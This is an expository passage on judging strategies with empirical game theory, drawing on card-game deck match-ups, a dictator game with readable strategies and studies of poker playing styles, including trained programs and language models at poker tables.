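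Players may also have chosen Dragapult for good reasons that the table leaves out, such as familiarity or the cost of cards. Large tournaments reward consistent results over several rounds as well as a high win rate. If less experienced players favoured Dragapult, its win rates would understate its strength, though the bias would have to be at least 3.4 points in every match-up to bring Dragapult to 50%.

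The decks also form cycles. Dragapult beats Charizard Noctowl, which beats Gardevoir, which beats Dragapult. Cycles make short-term forecasts hard. Ramos and Soria used the replicator equation to predict that Grimmsnarl, Mega Absol and Gardevoir would all gain players. A day after the data ended, Mega Absol and Gardevoir were rising, but Grimmsnarl was falling, probably because more people were playing Mega Absol, which beats it.

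### Strategies that can read each other

In a dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides alone whether to share it. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, changed the game so that each player's strategy is a short written document and the dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's document. A language model reads both and decides whether the dictator shares equally or takes everything. Each pair plays twice, swapping roles. With 60 units to divide and diminishing returns to wealth, the payoffs over the two rounds are:

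| | Other player shares | Other player takes |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| Take | 7.55 | 4.11 |

These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, and taking would be dominant if decisions could not depend on the opponent's document. Among Glass's nine strategies, however, the one that always took finished last. The top three all set conditions:

- Mirror, with 59.06 points, shares with anyone who would share with it.
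- Cooperation Coalition, with 59.01, takes from players who take and from players who are generous to them.
- Chivalry, with 57.65, treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares.

No strategy was strictly dominated, because each one did at least as well as every other against some opponent. The highest score against the strategy that always takes was 4.11, and eight of the nine strategies earned it. The ninth, which always shares, earned 6.87 against Mirror, the highest score against that opponent. Six of the nine were weakly dominated, and the other three ranked highest.

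This result holds only for this pool. Glass points out that no strategy can be even weakly dominant among all possible documents, because someone could always write a document that recognises and punishes it. The order at the top also depends on Chivalry being in the pool. Chivalry and Mirror share, while Chivalry and Cooperation Coalition take from each other. Without Chivalry, Cooperation Coalition would have beaten Mirror by 54.9 to 52.2.

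Two other language models agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, but changing even one entry can create or remove weak dominance. Glass also simulated populations that started from 2,000 random mixes and shifted towards higher-paying strategies. Under strong selection, about 80% ended with equal shares of Mirror, Cooperation Coalition and a third conditional strategy. In the rest, Chivalry survived, Cooperation Coalition almost vanished, and some weakly dominated strategies persisted because hardly any players remained to punish them.

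### Beating the play

One further standard for judging a strategy is easier to meet than dominance. Schlag (2020), in *How to Play Out of Equilibrium*, says that a strategy "beats the play" if, whatever the others do, it earns at least as much on average as the players it might replace. In a two-player game where the existing players use *a* and *b*, strategy *s* must satisfy

½*u*(*s*, *a*) + ½*u*(*s*, *b*) ≥ ½*u*(*a*, *b*) + ½*u*(*b*, *a*)

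for every possible *a* and *b*.

A researcher can test a candidate strategy on data from mixed opponents by removing one recorded player at random, putting the candidate in that seat, and comparing its average payoff with the recorded players' average. The candidate passes if it does at least as well. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the recorded average is always 0. In rock-paper-scissors, rock would pass on the field with three scissors and fail on the field with three papers, while choosing evenly among the three moves would pass on both.

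When *b* equals *s*, the condition becomes *u*(*s*, *s*) ≥ *u*(*a*, *s*), so only a strategy that is in equilibrium with itself can meet it. Many such strategies still fail, as in the stag hunt, where hunting hare fails when the recorded players both hunted stag, and hunting stag fails when both hunted hare.

When nothing passes, Schlag measures each strategy's shortcoming, the most by which it can fall below the recorded average. Applied to the four familiar prisoner's dilemma strategies with δ at 0.9, and with only those four in the data, the shortcomings are:

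| Strategy | Shortcoming | Worst case in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat or Grim | 5.5 | Always Defect playing Always Cooperate |
| Always Cooperate | 10 | Two players who always defect |
| Always Defect | 16 | Two players who reciprocate |

A strategy can do well against the recorded players' average payoff without being close to a best response, since those players may have done badly. The comparison is still useful to someone who cannot predict the opponents. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction with five bidders, Schlag recommends bidding five sixths of the object's value, and the payoff from this bid is never more than one thirtieth of that value below the recorded average.

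### What a simulation should report

Researchers who rank strategies by simulation should first explain how they chose the opponent types and how many of each they included. Publishing the full payoff table is even better, because readers can then remove duplicate strategies or change the weights to match the opponents they expect. If the top strategy changes when a family of similar strategies is counted once instead of three times, the ranking depends on which strategies were entered.

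Researchers should test a strategy against opponents that played no part in tuning it. They should hold out whole families of similar programs, because a program held out at random may have close relatives in the training set. For example, a program trained against scissors players will learn to play rock, and it will do just as well against scissors players it has never met. Only a held-out paper player would expose its weakness.

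Rankings should include uncertainty, as should the individual results. In the trading-card data, a match-up with about 100 games had a margin of error of 9 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for one with 2,845 games. Researchers can estimate how often each strategy comes first by repeating the tournament or, as Ramos and Soria did, by redrawing each payoff from its range of uncertainty.

The length of the game and its payoffs also need to be varied, because both can change which strategy is best, as they do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Modest changes can matter when the leading strategies are close. Mirror beat Cooperation Coalition in Glass's tournament with 60 units to divide, but Cooperation Coalition would have won if the players had made the same decisions with 56 units.

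## Playing styles in poker as a test case

Poker players often advise one another to play loosely at a cautious table and cautiously at a loose one. If that advice is right, no playing style is best at every table. Online card rooms record millions of hands that people play with their own money, so researchers can check the advice against what different styles earn.

### Texas Hold'em and the four styles

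In Texas Hold'em, each player receives two private cards. Two players must put in small forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, so there is always something to win. The players then take turns to fold, call or raise. Three shared cards appear face up, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting after each step. At the end, the player with the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared cards takes the pot. A player also wins, whatever their cards, if everyone else folds. In the no-limit version, players can bet all their chips at any point. Players usually measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands.

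Writers on poker describe a player's style with two measures. The entry rate is the share of hands in which a player chooses to put money in before the shared cards appear. Players with a low entry rate are tight, and those with a high one are loose. The aggression factor compares attacking moves with calls:

aggression factor = (bets + raises) / calls.

A player who bets or raises 30 times and calls 15 times has an aggression factor of 2. Together the two measures give four styles, shown here with common cut-offs and nicknames.

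| | Enters under 25% of pots | Enters 25% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression factor of 2 or more | Tight-aggressive ("Shark") | Loose-aggressive ("Gambler") |
| Aggression factor below 2 | Tight-passive ("Rock") | Loose-passive ("Fish") |

The value of a bluff depends on the opponent's style. Suppose a player with a worthless hand bets 10 chips at a pot of 10, and the opponent folds with probability *f*. The bluff earns 10*f* − 10(1 − *f*) = 20*f* − 10 chips on average. It gains 4 chips against a tight opponent who folds 70% of the time and loses 4 against a loose one who folds 30% of the time.

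### What the styles earned online

Ponsen, Tuyls and colleagues (2009), in *An evolutionary game-theoretic analysis of poker strategies*, collected 318,535 no-limit games between 20,441 people at an online site, with two to nine players at a table. They turned the records into an empirical game in which each strategy is a whole style:

1. They split each player's record into blocks of 100 games and gave the player a style for each block. They left out anyone with fewer than 100 games.
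2. They averaged each style's winnings for each combination of styles at a table.
3. To find what a style would earn in a given population, they drew many tables at random from that population and averaged the recorded payoffs. They then used the replicator equation to work out how the population would change.

When Ponsen and colleagues sorted players by aggression alone, the whole population became aggressive, and when they sorted players by entry rate alone, it became tight. The second result seems to contradict the advice to play loosely at a tight table. They suggest that varying the entry rate may benefit only players who are aggressive later in the hand, which this calculation did not include.

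They then used the four styles, leaving out one at a time.

| Style left out | Where the population settled |
|---|---|
| Loose-aggressive | 80% tight-aggressive, 17% loose-passive, 3% tight-passive |
| Loose-passive | About 65% tight-aggressive |
| Tight-passive | About 40% tight-aggressive, with loose-aggressive slightly ahead |
| Tight-aggressive | A mix of the two passive styles |

Tight-aggressive play did best in two of the three populations that included it. In the third, which had no tight-passive players, loose-aggressive play did better. Aggressive play did better than passive play except in the population without tight-aggressive players, where loose-aggressive play did worse than the passive styles. When all four styles were present, the population could settle at either of two mixes, both mostly tight-aggressive.

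Ponsen and colleagues conclude that aggressive strategies usually "dominate" passive ones, but they do not mean dominance in the formal sense. As with the hawks and doves, styles that coexist in a settled mix earn the same, so loose-passive players earn as much as tight-aggressive ones in the mix where 80% of players are tight-aggressive.

### Adding random exploration

People also try styles that have not earned much so far. Ponsen and colleagues therefore ran a second model in which players choose styles at random, favouring those that have earned more. The parameter τ, set to 0.1 here, controls how freely players explore. With all four styles available, the population settled at 56% tight-aggressive, 25% tight-passive, 17% loose-aggressive and 2% loose-passive.

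These shares do not mean that all four styles earn the same, because exploration keeps weak styles alive. In this model, the population stops changing when, for any two styles *i* and *j*,

*F*ᵢ − *F*ⱼ = τ × ln(*x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ),

where *F* is a style's average payoff and *x* its share. The final shares therefore reveal how far each style falls behind the leader, in the units of the payoff table.

| Style | Share | Payoff below tight-aggressive |
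|---|---|---|
| Tight-aggressive | 56% | 0 |
| Tight-passive | 25% | 0.08 |
| Loose-aggressive | 17% | 0.12 |
| Loose-passive | 2% | 0.33 |

At this mix, tight-passive players earn slightly more than loose-aggressive ones, so aggression alone does not make a style better. The percentages also depend on τ. If τ were 0.2 and the payoffs stayed the same, the tight-aggressive share would fall to about 42%.

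Ponsen and colleagues consider the model with exploration more realistic, partly because loose-passive play comes last in it, which matches the opinion of poker experts. Because they used that opinion to help choose between the models, they cannot also count the match as evidence that the experts are right.

Other records support the ranking, however. Card Player's *What Scientists Have Learned From Studying Poker Players* describes a Cornell sociologist's analysis of 27 million hands at six-player tables. Tight-aggressive players won the most at all stakes, and loose-passive players lost the most. The great majority of loose-aggressive players also lost heavily, though a few profited. Players at higher stakes tended to be more tight-aggressive, so the mix of opponents changes as a player moves up.

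### What the records cannot show

The cut-offs between styles are conventions. *Identifying Player's Strategies in No Limit Texas Hold'em Poker* (2013) describes a scheme in which players are tight if they fold at least 72% of hands and aggressive if their aggression factor is above 1. A player who enters 26% of pots, folds the other 74% of hands and has an aggression factor of 1.5 is tight-aggressive under that scheme but loose-passive under the cut-offs in the table above.

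A hundred games are also too few to measure a style precisely. A player with a 22% chance of entering each pot is tight, but will enter at least 25 pots in about 27% of 100-game blocks and count as loose. The aggression factor depends on even fewer decisions. A player with 20 bets and raises and 10 calls counts as aggressive, but with one more call would count as passive.

Luck can affect both a player's style label and their winnings. A player dealt unusually good cards over a block of 100 games will probably bet and raise more and also win more. Since Ponsen and colleagues took both the label and the payoff from the same games, some of the apparent benefit of aggression may be due to good cards.

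Averaging removes some of the noise, but each average would cover few games. Giving every combination of the four styles at every table size from two to nine its own row would take 710 rows, with fewer than 450 games per row on average. Individual results are very noisy over so few games. In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) used a database of 77 million online hands to study skill and luck. They found that skill outweighs chance only after about 1,500 hands. The most successful tenth of regular players in one six-month period won 32.7 big blinds per 100 hands, but only 5.1 in the following six months.

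Leaving out people with fewer than 100 games probably matters, because 59% of players in the same data had played fewer than 100 hands, and players with fewer hands tended to do worse. The site's commission matters too, because Ponsen and colleagues treat poker as zero-sum, but players paid the site about 6.6 big blinds for every 100 hands. The site took nothing from hands that ended before the shared cards appeared, so the commission favours players who enter few pots or win them early.

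The greatest difficulty is that players choose their own styles. Experienced players may prefer tight-aggressive play and also be better at reading opponents. If so, some of the profit attributed to the style in the payoff table comes from their skill. The replicator equation assumes that a loose-passive player who switches to tight-aggressive play will earn the average profit for that style, but someone who starts raising more without knowing when to stop could easily do worse than before.

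### Programs trained against particular styles

A simulation can avoid that difficulty by putting the same program at different tables. Barone and While (2000), in *Adaptive Learning for Poker*, started with a simple tight-aggressive program and placed it at a table with three tight-passive and six loose-aggressive opponents. The program chose its moves from its chance of winning, its position in the betting order, the cost of staying in and the stage of the hand, with separate settings for each type of opponent. After every 25 uses of a group of settings, the simulation compared slightly and randomly altered versions with the old settings and kept the more profitable version.

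After 1,000 sessions of 100 hands, Barone and While froze the settings for each type of opponent and tested them against nine opponents of a single type. The table gives the average return per session in chips. Each player started a session with 1,000 chips.

| Program | Nine tight-passive opponents | Nine loose-aggressive opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | −528 | 5,294 |
| Trained against tight-passive play | 1,978 | 4,222 |
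| Trained against loose-aggressive play | −361 | 6,119 |

Each trained program did best against the opponents it had trained on, and worse than the other program against the opponents it had not. Tight-passive players raise only with strong cards and fold when others raise, so the program trained against them learned to bluff when it was among the last to act and nobody had bet. The program trained against loose-aggressive players, who rarely fold, learned to bluff less and to call more of their raises, which often came with weak cards.

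The program trained against loose-aggressive play has the higher average return if the chance of a loose-aggressive table is above about 55%. It also beat the starting program at both tables, although Barone and While did not test whether its small lead at the tight table was due to chance.

The opponents followed fixed rules and could not learn to call the bluffs. Barone and While's one outside test was an email tournament with 987 entrants, where their program finished in the top 22%. The tournament had different betting rules, and one result in a game with so much luck is weak evidence of the program's skill.

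More recently, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a program to recognise styles for itself in Leduc hold'em and two-player Kuhn poker. Its opponents included earlier versions of itself and deliberately flawed players, some too aggressive and some too cautious. The program reads a record of all earlier hands against the same opponent before each decision.

Against flawed opponents in Leduc, the program won about 1.0 big blind a hand, compared with 0.5 for a program trained only by self-play. In Kuhn poker, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the record of earlier hands, the program's winnings fell by about half, which means much of its advantage came from recognising the opponent's habits. It did about as well in Leduc against flawed players it had not met in training. However, those players also had fixed habits, and a two-player game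 does not involve facing several styles at once.

### Language models at mixed tables

In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) seated seven language models at one table for 50 no-limit tournaments of 20 hands each. Every model started each tournament with 1,000 chips. The models developed clearly different styles. Nobody assigned these styles, so the experiment has the same weakness as the online records, but every model played the same opponents.

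Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips, 15,730. It entered 28.6% of pots and had an aggression factor of 2.46, which made it loose-aggressive under the cut-offs that Ponsen and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 entered even more pots, 32.0%, and lost 1,060 chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the tightest player, entering 14.8%, and lost 2,095. The most aggressive model, Grok 4, came second with a gain of 3,705, and the most passive, Kimi K2, lost 12,558.

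The results at the top and bottom of the ranking are probably more than luck. Claude's gain was about three times its standard error across tournaments, which was about 5,100 chips. Grok's gain was only a little more than one standard error. Singla and colleagues also treat the middle of the ranking as a statistical tie.

The format probably favoured looser play than an ordinary online game does. The big blind rose from 10 to 100 chips during each tournament, so a player who waited for good cards lost a growing share of the starting chips to the blinds. The loose-aggressive win here therefore does not contradict online records in which tight-aggressive players win.

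*Game Arena* (2026) shows more clearly how skill can differ within a style. In its two-player poker matches among ten language models, GPT-5 mini raised with 98.3% of its hands when it opened the betting and lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.2 raised with 91.7% and won 46.6, the best result in the field. *Game Arena* attributes the difference largely to play after the shared cards appear. Another model lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands by playing too cautiously, far less than GPT-5 mini lost through poor aggressive play.

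### Whether players learn to play well

Even if one way of playing earns more, players may not learn to use it. The physicist Marco Alberto Javarone studied this in *Poker as a Skill Game* (2014), comparing two strategies instead of the four styles. Two players compete until one has all the chips. One follows a mathematical strategy based on the quality of the two private cards, and the other moves at random. The mathematical player wins about 80% of these matches, and so has a 51% chance of winning three in a row.

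Javarone (2015), in *Is Poker a Skill Game?*, then let the loser of each match adopt the winner's way of playing. If *x* is the share of mathematical players, it grows at a rate of 0.6*x*(1 − *x*), so they take over when matches last until one player is broke. When players met for only a single hand, the population could end up all mathematical or all random. Javarone's simulations fit the formula

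probability that mathematical play takes over = *x*^(3/2),

where *x* is now the starting share. Starting from half, mathematical play takes over only about 35% of the time. Javarone says that it needs a starting share above 70% to be the likelier winner, although the formula puts the figure at 63%.

Javarone (2016), in *Modeling Poker Challenges by Evolutionary Game Theory*, puts the mathematical player's chance of winning a single hand at about 20%, because most hands are weak and a careful player folds them. Folding loses the hand but saves chips. Players who copy the winner of each hand ignore the chips saved and learn to stop folding.

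Foote, Gooyabadi and Addleman (2023), in *Factors in Learning Dynamics Influencing Relative Strengths of Strategies in Poker Simulation*, tested directly how much the learning rule matters. They simulated a two-player game with one round of betting before the shared cards appear. A skilled player looks up the true chance that its cards are best, while a random player picks a number between 29% and 85% and believes it. Both then decide in the same way. A player who believes the chance of winning is *o*, and who bets *b* into a pot of *P*, expects to gain

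(2*o* − 1)*b* + *oP*.

If *o* is at least one half, the player bets everything. If *o* is lower, the player calls the smallest bet allowed when the expected gain is not negative, and otherwise folds. With *o* at 40% and a pot of 150, a player would call a bet of 100, for an expected gain of 40, but fold to a bet of 10,000.

Each of 200 players had an urn of marbles in two colours, one for skilled and one for random play, and drew a marble before each hand to decide how to play it. The two colours started in equal numbers, which then changed under one of four learning rules. Each simulation lasted a million hands.

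| Learning rule | Marbles added after each hand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count wins | The winner adds one | No clear trend |
| Count chips won | The winner adds one for each chip won | Random play pulls ahead |
| Count gains and losses | Both add 10,000 plus their gain or minus their loss | 54% of marbles skilled |
| Count both and forget | As above, after discarding 1% of old marbles | 70% of marbles skilled |

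The players learn nothing from counting wins, because a skilled player wins only 49.8% of hands against a random one. Skilled players do better by losing less with weak cards. Real players may also make the mistake of counting wins, since Card Player reports that people who win the most pots tend to lose money overall.

Foote and colleagues explain the success of random play under the second rule by the fact that nobody remembers losses. That can only be part of the reason. A two-player hand is zero-sum, so skilled players, who come out ahead against random ones, must also win more chips in those hands than the random players do. Random play must therefore get its advantage from hands in which both players play randomly. In these hands, players often bet everything on poor cards, and the winner adds a very large number of marbles.

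The rules that count losses correct this. Losing all 10,000 chips adds no marbles, folding after putting in 50 adds 9,950, and winning everything adds 20,000. The average number of marbles added is therefore 10,000 plus the average payoff, so the way of playing with the higher average payoff becomes more common. This happens slowly because most hands add thousands of marbles to whichever way of playing the player used. Neither rule had produced a complete takeover after a million hands, though Foote and colleagues expect skilled play to take over eventually.

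Forgetting helps only in small amounts. When players discarded 5% or 10% of their old marbles after each hand, the skilled share stopped between 50% and 60%. At 10%, a result from fifty hands earlier keeps only about half a percent of its original weight, so a few lucky or unlucky hands could settle a player's beliefs. Players soon ended up either always playing skilfully or always playing at random.
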